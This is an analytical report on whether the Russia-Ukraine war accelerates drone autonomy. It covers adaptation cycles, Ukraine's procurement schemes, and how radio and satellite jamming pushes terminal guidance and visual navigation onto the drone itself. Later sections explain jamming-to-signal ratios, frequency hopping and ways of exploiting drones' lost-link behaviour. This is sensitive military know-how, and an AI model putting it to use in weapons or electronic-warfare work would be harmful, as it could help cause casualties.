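# Rapid battlefield iteration as a driver of AI capability and autonomy

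## What is the claim, and what does it take to test it?

In the war between Russia and Ukraine, drones now cause most of the casualties. A pilot on the ground steers most of them, usually over a radio link, and both armies have become good at breaking that link since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Engineers on both sides have responded by moving parts of the pilot's job into software that runs on the drone. From this experience, many officials, investors and researchers make the general claim that active wars speed up machine autonomy, because developers quickly learn how their systems perform in real use, face a real enemy, and work for customers who tolerate a lot of failure.

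*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) calls it "close to certain" that wars other than direct clashes between great powers speed the development and spread of AI-enabled capabilities. Its clearest case is Ukraine, where it says the war has cut development cycles from years to months, under combat conditions that no test range can reproduce. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), based on 18 months of visits to factories and frontline units, likewise describes Ukraine as "a fast-feedback, live-fire test range". McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting altogether.

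In its strongest form, the claim is that war makes machines more capable, does so sooner than peace would have, and shifts decisions from people to machines. Evidence for one of these effects is not necessarily evidence for the others.

### Three mechanisms

In a feedback loop, developers learn how their product performs in use and change it accordingly. In Ukraine this loop can be very short. Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, reports design changes that take months, weeks or sometimes days, and describes units whose drone pilots also repair and modify the drones. (Zagorodnyuk was Ukraine's defence minister in 2019–2020 and has an interest in presenting its methods as a model.) A shorter loop allows more attempts in a year, which helps as long as the developer learns something from each one. War Room, a US Army War College publication, has published a much stronger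 claim, that AI targeting systems succeed only when developers test and train them with real users in combat. This is hard to reconcile with the amount of testing that Ukrainian firms do far from the front.

A real enemy trying to defeat a drone will find weaknesses that its designers never tested. This happened to the American manufacturer Skydio in 2022, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a think-tank study that relies heavily on interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officers. Skydio had built its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, which assumed little interference, so the drone used fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jamming cut its communications. Skydio's staff made more than 30 trips to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024, and the newer X10D can resist jamming and navigate without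 GPS.

The enemy also keeps changing the problem. New camouflage or a new decoy creates distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The analyst Samuel Bendett told International Policy Digest that the war is speeding up development but that early AI-enabled autonomy adapts poorly to fast-changing conditions. So adversarial pressure can make a product less effective as well as improve it. Some of this pressure can also be created without a war. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) reports that most commercial firms cannot get access to test space with realistic field conditions, and that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, wants to provide it. If a well-equipped range can supply much of the same pressure, part of the advantage of war is due to a shortage of good ranges.

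An army at war may be a customer that tolerates failure. Operators told CSIS that small attack drones succeed only about 10 to 15 per cent of the time on most missions. A guidance module that fails half the time improves on that record, so an army short of soldiers has good reason to use it. Technicians who work with AI-enhanced weapons told The New York Times that they are brittle, limited and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control, yet frontline units use them daily. Unfinished products therefore reach users earlier, and learning can start sooner.

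The mechanisms can occur separately. A web company has short feedback loops and can tolerate failures without being under military attack. A military exercise with powerful jammers has something like an adversary, but its results may take years to reach a product. If war does speed up autonomy, it matters which mechanism is responsible, since a peacetime programme could copy some of them.

### The weapons and the functions

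An FPV (first-person-view) drone is a small, cheap drone, usually with four rotors, that a pilot flies using its onboard camera, most often to crash it into a target. A fibre-optic drone replaces the radio link with a thin cable that it unreels as it flies. Mid-range strike drones are fixed-wing drones that hit targets behind the front, at distances Zagorodnyuk puts at roughly 30 to 300 kilometres. The American-made Hornet, for example, has a range of more than 200 kilometres, according to a defence source who spoke to the military publisher Janes (2026). Long-range strike drones hit targets deeper inside the enemy's country, such as refineries and airfields.

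Electronic warfare (EW) is the contest over radio signals. Jamming overwhelms a radio or satellite-navigation signal with interference, so that the pilot loses control of the drone or the drone can no longer determine its position. Spoofing transmits a false signal that the receiver processes as real, which can send a drone the wrong way without any sign of trouble.

Software can take over many parts of a flight. The most important here are visual navigation (finding the drone's position by comparing camera images with stored maps or earlier images), target recognition (detecting and classifying objects in an image) and terminal guidance (steering the drone over the last stretch to a target, usually one that a person has chosen). The New York Times found that Ukrainian drones in 2025 could also take off, hover, and track and pursue a target without a pilot. Autonomy in this sense means that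 a machine performs a particular function without human input at that moment. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), also classifies autonomy by function, under headings such as mobility, targeting and intelligence. CEPA, a Washington policy institute, warns that automating such tasks does not by default make a weapon fully autonomous.

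A drone can be autonomous in one function but not another. Ukrainian long-range drones usually follow a route of more than 1,000 waypoints, and an onboard computer checks their position against stored satellite and terrain images. But according to CSIS, a person does most of the steering during the final approach of the Lyutyi, one of the best-known of these drones.

Ukrainian firms mostly train small models on small datasets so that the models run on cheap chips. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* distinguishes such narrow machine-learning tasks from broader AI, which needs far more processing power. These small models are a different kind of product from frontier AI, meaning the leading laboratories' most capable general-purpose models, and progress in one does not imply progress in the other.

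### One attack, stage by stage

In 2025 a Ukrainian crew attacked warehouses at Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. Another pilot had already sent two ordinary drones, and Russian jammers had stopped both. The third attempt used a Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The New York Times described the division of labour as follows.

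| Stage | What people did | What the machine did |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the position | Assigned the attack after signs of a Russian drone team appeared | A surveillance drone supplied the images |
| Flight to the area | The pilot, Lipa, flew the Bumblebee | Sent back camera images |
| Choosing the target | Lipa and the navigator, Bober, checked the images and a digital map and agreed on a building | Showed the building on camera |
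| Approval | Lipa flipped a switch | Took over the flight |
| Final descent | Nothing; the radio link failed on the way down | Stayed fixed on the building and corrected heading and speed |
| Checking the result | The crew judged the effect | Another drone filmed the impact |

The Bumblebee drone did little beyond terminal guidance. A person approved the strike before the link failed, and after that the crew could no longer call the drone back. The strike also produced little feedback. The drone hit an outside wall, and nobody could tell whether it had harmed any Russian soldiers.

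The work may have been divided differently in a Russian drone attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times, Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage concluded that the drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas. The investigators believe that an operator programs such a drone to fly to a place, where it picks a target, such as a propane tank, from the kinds of object it has learned to recognise. If they are right, a person chose the petrol station and the drones selected what to strike there.

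### Four meanings of "faster"

People use "faster" to describe four kinds of change, and a war could affect each one differently. Developers may invent a technique that nobody had before, or adapt an existing one to a new use or a new countermeasure. An army may field a working system at scale. Commanders may delegate, giving a machine a decision that a person used to make.

Much of what CSIS describes is adaptation of existing technology. Skydio developed its object tracking in 2014 for consumer drones, where it was first used to follow athletes. Respeecher, a start-up that had made synthetic voices for Hollywood, supplied the algorithms that Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, uses to tell a drone from a cruise missile by its sound. Adaptation can be hard and valuable, but it is weak evidence that war produces new science.

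The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics shows that adaptation and fielding can be fast while delegation stays the same. Its Underdog module attaches to an FPV drone and provides terminal guidance. Early versions worked over the last 400 metres of a flight. By summer 2025 the fifth version of the software worked over 2,000 metres, and updates had also enabled it to follow moving vehicles. The New York Times reported that the company had supplied more than 50,000 modules by the end of that year. The pilot still picked the object on the screen and approved the attack, as in the first version.

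Missing technology may not be the whole reason for that, because willingness to delegate the choice of target depends on more than technical skill. Toggweiler's *Ukraine*, an article for the Swiss site Watson, reports that a Ukrainian unit killed Russian soldiers with autonomous drones in a test two years before the news came out in June 2026. According to *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), a Lithuanian report from Lrytas, the technology's maker called it a test and said it never went into wider use. If that account is accurate, Ukraine had a working technique in about 2024 and held back from using it widely. Dubow's *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (2026) describes the reverse in Russia, which lags in frontier AI but seems to have let AI choose the target at Zaporizhzhia.

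### What would count as evidence

To say that the war sped something up is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the war. Autonomy was already advancing. SIPRI found in 2017 that weapons were using it for mobility, targeting and intelligence, and that the technology for acquiring targets autonomously already existed. Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that the computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones are commercial goods, which Nvidia does not sell in Russia but which are available on resale markets. Even Kempkey and colleagues concede that much of today's investment in autonomous systems may owe little to any particular war.

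Nobody can rerun the years since 2022 without the invasion, so the evidence has to come from the trend before it, the progress of peacetime programmes over the same years, and the order of events within single projects. The order of events is fairly good evidence in the case of NORDA. Its co-founder, Nazar Bigun, was making ordinary FPV drones until frontline pilots reported that countermeasures were cutting their success rates, and then he turned to terminal guidance. The evidence is weaker for the Bumblebee. Janes reports that the first version, which Ukraine also used, needed many upgrades, including automatic speed control for the last phase of an interception. But the soldiers who described the upgrades were at an American evaluation, and their account does not show how much of the improvement came from combat.

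A sound test of capability measures performance under fixed conditions separately from success against the current enemy. Suppose that jamming cuts a drone's hit rate from 40 per cent to 10, and a software update brings it back to 40. The drone can now do something under jamming that the old version could not, but it is no more effective than it was before the jamming began. Counting changes would not capture this difference. Counts of activity have the same weakness. President Zelensky announced in May 2026 that Ukraine had quadrupled its mid-range strikes between February and April, which could reflect better software or simply more drones.

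Better measures exist, but each has gaps. Heather Roff, whose work the Future of Life Institute describes, coded deployed weapons on about 20 variables, such as navigation, homing and target identification, and combined them into indices. These show which functions a weapon has, but a yes-or-no code leaves out how well it performs them. Hit rates are a more direct measure of performance. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, a very large gain if it holds. However, "success" there means a hit within a reasonable radius, and the study's informants include the people who make and use the systems. Results also do not carry over from one function to another. Detecting and ramming a small drone in the air is much harder than hitting a building that a pilot has already picked out. Defense Daily's *Development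 Of Autonomous Targeting For Bumblebee Drone Progressing But Work To Do* (2026) reports that officials and operators at a US Army test in July 2026 judged that the Bumblebee's software for the harder task needed more work before production.

Sources without a stake are the hardest to find. The figure of more than 1,000 Bumblebee combat flights by spring 2025 comes from a manufacturer's pamphlet. Schmidt's company, Perennial Autonomy, is among the main firms in what The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, calls the AI transformation of the Ukrainian front, and it also makes the Hornet. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026) reports that the company declined to comment on the Hornet's piloting system and that the Ukrainian army did not reply to questions about it. Physical evidence is more trustworthy. Conflict Armament Research,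 a private investigation firm, has found AI-enhanced components in downed Russian drones. Statements against interest also help. A Russian technical report on a captured Bumblebee predicted that the technology would prove effective. Its writers had no product to sell, though they may have had reasons to exaggerate the threat.

Ukraine is the main case because all three mechanisms are present there on a very large scale. Two states with arms industries have fought for years, and both use jamming heavily and keep changing their drones. Ukraine alone made 4 million drones in 2025, by Zagorodnyuk's account. Journalists and investigators have also had unusual access to crews, factories and wreckage.

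That same concentration makes it hard to tell causes apart. Short loops, a capable enemy and tolerance for failure arrived together with foreign venture capital, plentiful cheap civilian electronics and a shortage of infantry, and any of these might account for part of the progress. Comparing Ukraine with Russia helps a little. Zagorodnyuk describes Ukraine's system as dispersed among hundreds of firms and volunteer groups and Russia's as centralised, so the comparison can suggest which way of organising development works better in wartime. It cannot show how far either country would have got in peace, because both are at war.

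## How fast do the two sides adapt to each other?

Published estimates of how fast Russia and Ukraine adapt to each other range from two days to about six months, mostly because they measure different things. A full adaptation cycle runs from the appearance of a new weapon or tactic to the enemy's working counter, then to the first side's fix for that counter. Few popular estimates cover both halves of the cycle, and some cover neither.

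### Where the figures come from

The figure of about six weeks has the clearest origin. It comes from *Mass Precision Strike* (Bronk and Watling, 2024), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. Bronk and Watling estimated that, as of mid-2023, a drone's new navigation or control system worked at its best for about two weeks and then lost effectiveness over the next four. Six to 12 weeks after the system was introduced, the enemy had enough data on its signals to start jamming or spoofing it all along the front. Near a specialised anti-drone system such as Russia's Shipovnik-Aero, that took only about two weeks.

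These numbers come from visits to training sites and from interviews with Ukrainian operators, technicians and General Staff officers in 2022 and 2023. They cover only how long the enemy took to respond with a counter. Bronk and Watling concluded that a drone force needs updated software, sensors and radios every six to 12 weeks. A RUSI commentary still repeated that interval in 2026, more than two years after the interviews.

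Sources that give figures in months usually also report that the cycle is getting faster. According to The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025), new battlefield technologies lasted about seven months in 2022, five or six in 2023, three or four in 2024, and only four to six weeks by early 2025. The article gives no source for these figures. They measure how long a technology stayed in service before being replaced, which depends on supply and ordinary improvement as well as on the enemy. The 2023 figure is also much longer than RUSI's, though both could be right if units kept using equipment long after the Russians had learned to jam it.

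An article for the Modern War Institute at West Point quotes a British defence official's estimate that the war produces new drone capabilities every two to three weeks. This estimate measures how often new capabilities appear. With hundreds of manufacturers, one could appear every two weeks even if each took a year to develop. For peacetime, the article uses a common figure of 12 years, the average time American firms take to deliver the first version of a new weapon system. Comparing 12 years for a complete weapon with two weeks for a changed radio greatly exaggerates how much war speeds up development.

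The claim that some changes take days has the weakest support. Lovenko, a content manager at a Ukrainian software company, writes in *Lessons from Ukraine* that updates must ship within 48 to 72 hours. That figure is a requirement, not a measurement, and it excludes the time needed to find out why a drone has stopped working.

At the slow end, the military analyst Mick Ryan says in *The Adaptation Battle Intensifies* that "every six months it is a different war". This is a regular visitor's impression, but it fits with *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), which divides four years of drone development into eight phases. Each phase marks a qualitative change, such as the arrival of fibre-optic drones in 2024.

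Changing a drone's radio frequency or patching its software takes less time than fitting a new engine. The best-dated record of this difference is for the Geran, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed-136, a propeller-driven attack drone with a range of hundreds of kilometres. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* traces the Geran's changes, largely through drones that Ukraine has recovered.

| What changed on the Geran | Earlier step | Later step | Time between |
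|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite-navigation antenna | 8 elements, January 2025 | 16 elements, March 2025 | About 2 months |
| Radio that links drones in flight | First use, summer 2025 | Use on all series, early 2026 | Roughly half a year |
| Mobile-phone modem for sending data back | One drone, November 2023 | Almost all drones, June 2025 | 19 months |
| Jet propulsion | Iranian-made jet version, January 2024 | New airframes for jet speeds, 2026 | About 2 years or more |

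CSIS describes the two sides as adapting to each other over weeks. Its clearest evidence is a Geran drone that Ukrainian forces shot down on 15 October 2025, whose satellite receiver had been installed on 8 October. So a finished drone can reach combat within a week of leaving the factory, but the changes in the table took months or years to develop and spread. The dates of these changes are also imprecise, because Ukraine can only record a new part after finding one.

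None of this shows that the cycle has become shorter since 2022. Only The Strategist's series follows one quantity over time, and it has no source. Bronk and Watling predicted that the time needed to produce a counter would fall towards two weeks as AI took over more of the analysis of unfamiliar signals. That is plausible, but checking it would require timing the same kind of change in the same way at two different dates.

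### From a Ukrainian unit to the factory and back

The shortest Ukrainian feedback loop runs entirely within the army. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) reports on a visit to an electronic-warfare unit whose commander expects soldiers to identify unfamiliar signals, test countermeasures on their own and share what works with other units. For a time the unit brought down Russian drones by imitating their operators' commands. The analyst Thomas Withington told Laichter and Moroziuk that "any advantage you get is temporary".

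When fixing a problem means changing the product, the unit has to reach the manufacturer. The Modern War Institute article describes firms that regularly send engineers and senior staff to visit frontline troops. It also describes mobile workshops inside battalions, where engineers repair and upgrade drones and report back to company headquarters. A Ukrainian special-operations commander said that no product was fully ready for combat when the army bought it, and that soldiers and engineers finished the work together in the trenches.

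This works well for a unit that knows the right firm. Brave1, a state programme for defence technology, exists partly to help units that don't. The government launched it in April 2023, according to United24 Media's *Brave1 Market Lets Ukrainian Troops Trade Combat Points for Unmanned Ground Vehicles*. Its head, Andrii Hrytseniuk, said in an RBC-Ukraine interview, *За рік на Brave1 Market було продано дронів на понад 35 млрд*, that different parts of the army used to work with different manufacturers, and no manufacturer could talk to every unit. Brave1 passes problems between units, firms, investors and ministries. It also drafts changes to the rules, and Hrytseniuk counts six laws and more than 50 government resolutions so far.

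Brave1 also gives start-ups grants of between 500,000 and 8 million hryvnias (roughly $11,000 to $180,000), depending on how mature the technology is. In consultation with the military, it drops fields that can now find other money and pushes those that the market has neglected. For example, Brave1's staff saw that many pilots were sitting next to their antennas, where an enemy drone could kill them, so about a year before the interview they made it a priority to let pilots work from a distant bunker. Even with official backing, remote piloting took about a year to become standard for interceptor drones, and Hrytseniuk says it is still spreading to bombers and mid-range strike drones.

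### Paying for confirmed hits

Since August 2025 Ukraine has tied part of its purchasing to mission results. A unit submits evidence from a mission, and officials award "ePoints" once they have confirmed the result. The unit can spend the points on Brave1 Market, an online catalogue. The Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Military units have ordered drones worth over UAH 1 billion* (2025) explains that the scheme connects this catalogue with DELTA, the army's battlefield-management software, and DOT-Chain Defence, an online ordering system. Delivery then took ten days on average. A year later it took about seven for goods in stock, according to Delo.ua's *За рік роботи маркетплейсу Brave1 Market військові замовили зброї на один мільярд*. The article also reports that the catalogue had more than 1,100 items and that units could earn points for reconnaissance, moving cargo and evacuating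 the wounded.

*Troops have placed $1 billion in orders in the first year*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports around 500,000 drones, ground robots and electronic-warfare systems for more than 400 units through DOT-Chain Defence. The ministry runs the scheme, but its figures cover orders and deliveries, which are easier to count than battlefield results. By the spring of 2026 about 95 per cent of drone units had joined, according to *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026), a report on the Ukrainian news site Censor.net. Most state-bought drones still reach the troops in other ways, though. *Fifteen months ago, Ukraine's online arms store for front-line units didn't exist* (Mukhina, 2026) puts the scheme's share of the Defence Procurement Agency's drones at one in five.

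The main effect on developers is a clear signal of demand. A firm whose drone stops working should lose orders quickly, because the people who fly the drones choose them. TechRadar's *Ukraine just launched a shocking system letting soldiers custom-order strike drones* reports that in August 2026 Brave1 also began letting units order drones built to their own specifications. The state awarded 914,101 points in one May, according to Janes, and it uses the results to rank units, identify trends and study the best performers.

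A points total is still a poor measure of a drone because it also depends on the crew's skill, the number of targets in the sector and the points awarded for each type of target, which the ministry can change. In late 2025 the ministry raised the reward for killing or severely wounding soldiers, and by March 2026 the recorded number of these casualties had reached 35,300 a month. Censor.net attributes the increase to the new reward, although units were also receiving more drones. The scheme also favours weapons that can earn points now. A guidance system that needs a year of failures before its first hit earns no points in that year, so its developers depend on grants or patient investors.

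Money and demand do not help if a unit cannot change what it has bought. Bronk and Watling argue that an army needs its own software teams, the legal right to alter its drones, and products with replaceable radios and sensors. Ukraine has only some of these. According to The Strategist, Ukraine's decentralised system had produced "a zoo of incompatible systems" by 2025, so a fix for one drone may not work on another. The state can also be slow. Lyuba Shipovich, head of the volunteer organisation Dignitas Ukraine, told The Strategist that certifying a mobile repair workshop took nine months, even though Dignitas had written the criteria itself.

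### The wreckage laboratory

Ukrainian engineers also learn from Russian weapons. An institution under Ukraine's Defence Ministry dismantles those recovered from the battlefield or from attacks on cities. *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones* (Laichter, October 2026) describes its work. Laichter agreed not to name the institution or its staff.

The researchers record a drone's basic features, then take it apart, map its internal systems, trace the components to their manufacturers and work out what each one does in flight. Their exhibits include a Canon camera, still in its shop casing, from a drone of late 2022. When Laichter visited, their newest find was a magnetometer, a small sensor that measures the Earth's magnetic field, which they had found in a Geran a week or two earlier. It might keep a drone on course while its satellite navigation is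 jammed. The researchers were still investigating its purpose and whether Russia could fit it in large numbers.

The researchers estimate that an effective countermeasure usually takes four to six months to develop, and that Russia can introduce further changes after two or three months. Russia could therefore modify the drone one to three times before Ukraine has a countermeasure to the first change. That countermeasure may still be useful if the later modifications affect other parts of the drone. A new engine or warhead, for example, doesn't protect its navigation. The researchers have some reason to stress how hard their job is, but few people outside Russia know the hardware better.

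RUSI's six weeks refers to a different task, so this apparently much slower pace is not evidence that the war has slowed down. RUSI's interviewees described how quickly an electronic-warfare unit learns to disrupt a new signal, while the laboratory has to understand an unfamiliar component and help develop equipment to counter it.

### How Russia adapts

Russia has tried to bring its drone development under central control. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov formed the Rubicon Centre in August 2024 to unite scattered projects. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) lists its responsibilities as research, procurement, training and combat operations. In principle this gives it a very short feedback loop, because the same organisation develops, buys and flies the drones.

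Maria Berlinska, whose organisation supports Ukrainian aerial reconnaissance, described Rubicon to RFE/RL as "Russia's best technological unit". In *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026) credit it with destroying 70 per cent of the drone units in one Ukrainian brigade. They also note that it seems to be somewhat independent of the Russian Defence Ministry and so able to develop its own tactics. Some of its success may come from this freedom, which the rest of the army lacks.

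It is less clear that Russia can extend this to the whole army. Drone detachments elsewhere have varied equipment and get much of their training from volunteer organisations. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations* warns that centralising them could make them worse. Rubicon has had trouble with its own growth, and Militarnyi's *Rapid Expansion Brings Systemic Problems to Russia's Rubikon Center* describes its problems in 2026 as a crisis.

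The Geran programme is also only loosely centralised. Two factories make the drone, one at Alabuga in Tatarstan and one in Izhevsk. CSIS finds that Alabuga tends to improvise while Izhevsk builds to a higher standard, and that they sometimes solve the same problem differently. Engineers can modify drones on the factory floor without lengthy recertification. They try a part in combat, standardise it if it works and drop it if it does not. For example, a Starlink satellite terminal appeared on a Geran in September 2024 but never became standard.

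One of these experiments improved the feedback loop itself. Early Gerans could not send back data about their flights. In November 2023 Ukrainians found one with a mobile-phone modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail fin. Ukrainian analysts thought the modem was meant to send back the drone's position over the local phone network. If the signal stopped before the drone reached its target, Russian planners could infer that air defences were nearby and send later drones around them. By the end of 2025 the modem had moved inside the body, and operators could steer some Gerans by live video.

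Russia sometimes reacts slowly. The share of Gerans that Ukraine intercepted rose from 77 per cent in February 2024 to 97 per cent in May. An apparent Russian technical report from later that year attributes the rise to a flaw in the antenna, which seems to have consisted of two four-element units side by side, and recommends a circular layout instead. CSIS finds a circular antenna on the Geran by January 2025, around eight months after the interception rate peaked. CSIS is not sure that the Geran ever carried the faulty model, so the flaw may not explain the whole rise. If it does, the fix alone took much longer than the six weeks people often quote for the cycle.

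Russia's greatest strength seems to be copying and mass production. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) finds that Ukraine usually introduces a technology first and that Russia copies it and spreads it effectively. Fibre-optic drones were an exception, since Russia introduced them first. Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* says that engineers can reproduce captured hardware within weeks, although encryption protects the software. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told The Strategist that the real competition was now in scaling. Central control probably helps more with spreading a proven change than with finding one. Russia's progress with drones in 2025 still brought no decisive breakthrough, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute.

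### Why faster changes can leave both sides where they were

An invented example shows what happens when both sides speed up. Suppose a drone succeeds on 60 per cent of its missions for six weeks, until the enemy counters it. Its success rate then falls to 20 per cent for six weeks, until its makers find a fix that restores it to 60. Over the 12 weeks, its success rate averages 40 per cent.

If the makers produce the fix in two weeks, the drone spends six weeks at 60 per cent and two at 20, and its average rises to 50. If the enemy also gets faster and counters each new version after two weeks, the drone spends two weeks at 60 per cent and two at 20, and its average falls back to 40.

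In general, if the counter takes *a* weeks and the fix takes *b* weeks, the average success rate in per cent is

20 + 40 × *a* / (*a* + *b*)

The average depends only on the ratio of the two times. In the last case the makers release a new version every four weeks instead of every 12, three times as often as at the start, but get the same result. If they took six weeks to release a fix while the counter still took two, the average would fall to 30 per cent. Each side therefore has good reason to hurry, even if neither ends up ahead.

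Real drones lose their effectiveness gradually rather than overnight. If the drone in this example stayed effective for two weeks and then declined steadily over four, as Bronk and Watling describe, its average in the first case would be about 33 per cent instead of 40. Shortening every stage by the same proportion would still leave the average unchanged, so the main result would hold. The example also assumes that the two sides take turns, which is a bigger simplification. Laichter's researchers say that Russia can introduce another modification while they are still working on the last one.

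The example also assumes the same number of flights every week, but an army can do better by saving a new technique for one attack. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans describe an operation near Pokrovsk in 2024 in which Russia brought in hundreds of drone operators, whose drones used a frequency that Ukrainian jammers did not cover. Several villages fell before the defenders adapted. It also helped that the Russians had picked a weaker unit to attack, but even a trivial technical change can help an army take ground if enough drones use it before the enemy develops a counter. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, say Ukraine made small gains in 2026 in a similar way, by fielding large numbers of precise drones faster than Russia could develop counters.

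### Which gains accumulate

Changing a drone's radio frequency does not improve its range or what it can recognise, so the whole gain is lost once the enemy can jam the new frequency. A better antenna does make the drone more capable. CSIS explains that a four-element antenna of the Russian Kometa type can resist three sources of interference and an eight-element one can resist seven. Later Gerans would therefore do much better than early ones against the jamming of 2023. The benefit is harder to see against current defences, because jamming has improved too. In early 2026 a Ukrainian Air Force official claimed that electronic warfare could still neutralise nearly half of the Gerans in some night attacks.

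A military also keeps the ability to build a new function after its enemy learns to counter it. The Geran began as a drone that flew to fixed coordinates, and by 2026 some versions could circle, search for a target and change course on an operator's command. Ukraine may find ways to disrupt the operator's video link, but Russian engineers will still know how to build it.

Some of the most durable gains are in supply chains, production and procedures rather than in the drone itself. Horowitz and colleagues report that nearly all Ukrainian drones relied on Chinese components in the first year of the war, and that the share had fallen to around 38 per cent by 2025. They expect production to grow to between five and six million drones and robots in 2026. Jamming cannot undo these gains, and Russian strikes have not seriously reduced production. Procedures can also outlast products. RUSI's *Octopus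 Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine's Air Defences* (2025) argues that the real value of Octopus, an interceptor developed with British help, is the process that produced an affordable counter and the factories to make it in quantity.

Experience also accumulates, at least while the people who have it survive and stay in the army. In Ukrainian General Staff data that Bronk and Watling saw in 2024, 10 per cent of drone operations succeeded, but specialised formations achieved success rates of as much as 70 per cent on some missions. That difference is about as large as the gain that CSIS's earlier study credited to autonomous navigation. The specialised formations may also have had better pilots and equipment from the start, but the comparison is a reason not to attribute every rise in hit rates to software.

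In the invented example, a faster enemy cannot cancel an improvement that raises the drone's success rate under jamming. Suppose that onboard software lets the drone finish some attacks after it loses its radio link, so that jamming cuts its success rate to 40 per cent instead of 20. If the counter and the fix take equally long, the average is then 50 per cent, whether each side takes six weeks or two. Jamming the next radio frequency sooner will no longer be enough, so the enemy has to find a way to defeat the software itself, for instance with decoys or camouflage.

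## Why does jamming push decisions onto the drone?

A small FPV drone depends mostly on the radio link to its pilot, and a long-range drone such as the Geran mostly on satellite navigation. When jamming breaks one of these links, the drone can do only what its own software allows, which gives developers a reason to put more functions on board.

### Why the pilot's link fails close to the target

A radio signal spreads out as it travels. In open space its strength falls with the square of the distance, so a signal from twice as far away arrives four times weaker. The drone's receiver picks up the operator and the jammer together, and the link fails when the jamming is too strong relative to the signal:

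jamming / signal = (jammer power / operator power) × (distance to operator / distance to jammer)²

If a drone is 10 km from its operator and 200 metres from a jammer of equal power, the operator is 50 times farther away, so the jamming is 50², or 2,500, times stronger than the operator's signal. At 1 km from the jammer, it would be only 100 times stronger. The jammer can therefore be small. With a hundredth of the operator's power, its jamming would still be 25 times stronger than the signal at 200 metres.

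The formula leaves out frequency hopping and terrain, among other things. If a radio hops between 100 channels, the jammer must spread its power over all of them, which cuts the ratio from 2,500 to 25. But a drone descends as it attacks, and hills or buildings can then block the operator's signal while the jammer beside the target still has line of sight to the drone. CSIS treats the operator's loss of line of sight as a problem separate from jamming, and terminal guidance helps with both.

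Portable Russian jammers cover a radius of roughly 200–300 metres around valuable equipment, according to CSIS, while others run on large generators and disrupt much wider areas. *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a 2024 Reuters story in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that jammers once protected only the most valuable equipment but had become common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles. Ukraine's own jammers also often interfere with Ukrainian drones in the same airspace.

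Near the target, a jammer may stop the pilot from steering the drone without cutting off its video. The control signal has to reach a receiver on the drone, which is close to the jammer. The video travels the other way, to a receiver about as far from the jammer as from the drone, so the jammer has no distance advantage there.

When a drone loses contact, it follows instructions written before the flight. Some Russian drones fly on, while others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. A Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" told Laichter and Moroziuk how his unit exploits the ones that turn back. The unit jams a drone until it retreats, stops jamming until the drone comes forward again, and repeats this until the drone runs out of fuel. Because a predictable reaction to lost contact is a weakness, the drone's makers have good reason to program a more useful one.

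### Losing the satellites

GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km above the Earth. By the same formula, the signal reaching a drone from a jammer 20 km away would be a million times stronger than the signal from a satellite of equal power. Receivers can pick satellite signals out of a lot of noise, and antennas like the Geran's can reject interference from some directions, but a defender with jammers around a city still starts with a huge advantage.

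Without satellite navigation, a drone can estimate its position from its compass, speed and motion sensors, but small errors build up. A drone that flies one degree off course will be about 1.7 km from its planned line after 100 km, which is enough to miss a power station.

Visual navigation can correct these errors by matching camera images of the ground to a stored map. Each good match removes the error that has built up since the last one. Visual odometry, which needs no map, measures how far the ground has shifted between one image and the next and adds up the movements, so its errors also grow over a long flight. It needs visible detail too. CSIS reports that Skydio's version at first worked only below 30 metres because the cameras could not pick up enough features from higher up. Skydio later extended it to 300 metres, partly by using a large amount of its own data.

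American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already matching camera images to stored ones in the 1980s, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russia's autonomous long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN. Engineers can now do this with an ordinary camera and a small, cheap computer, and can move the system from one type of drone to another.

Ukraine has a strong need for drones that can navigate despite jamming. Its long-range drones have to cross a strip of Russian electronic warfare about 60 km wide along the border, according to CSIS. In 2024 the American company Shield AI demonstrated its V-BAT reconnaissance aircraft in Ukraine, with software that combines data from cameras, GPS and motion sensors. The aircraft first flew on a test range against seven powerful jammers, then flew 95 km into contested territory, where it found a Russian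 air-defence battery and sent back the coordinates for a rocket strike. The software replaced a navigation signal, but people still decided whether to attack.

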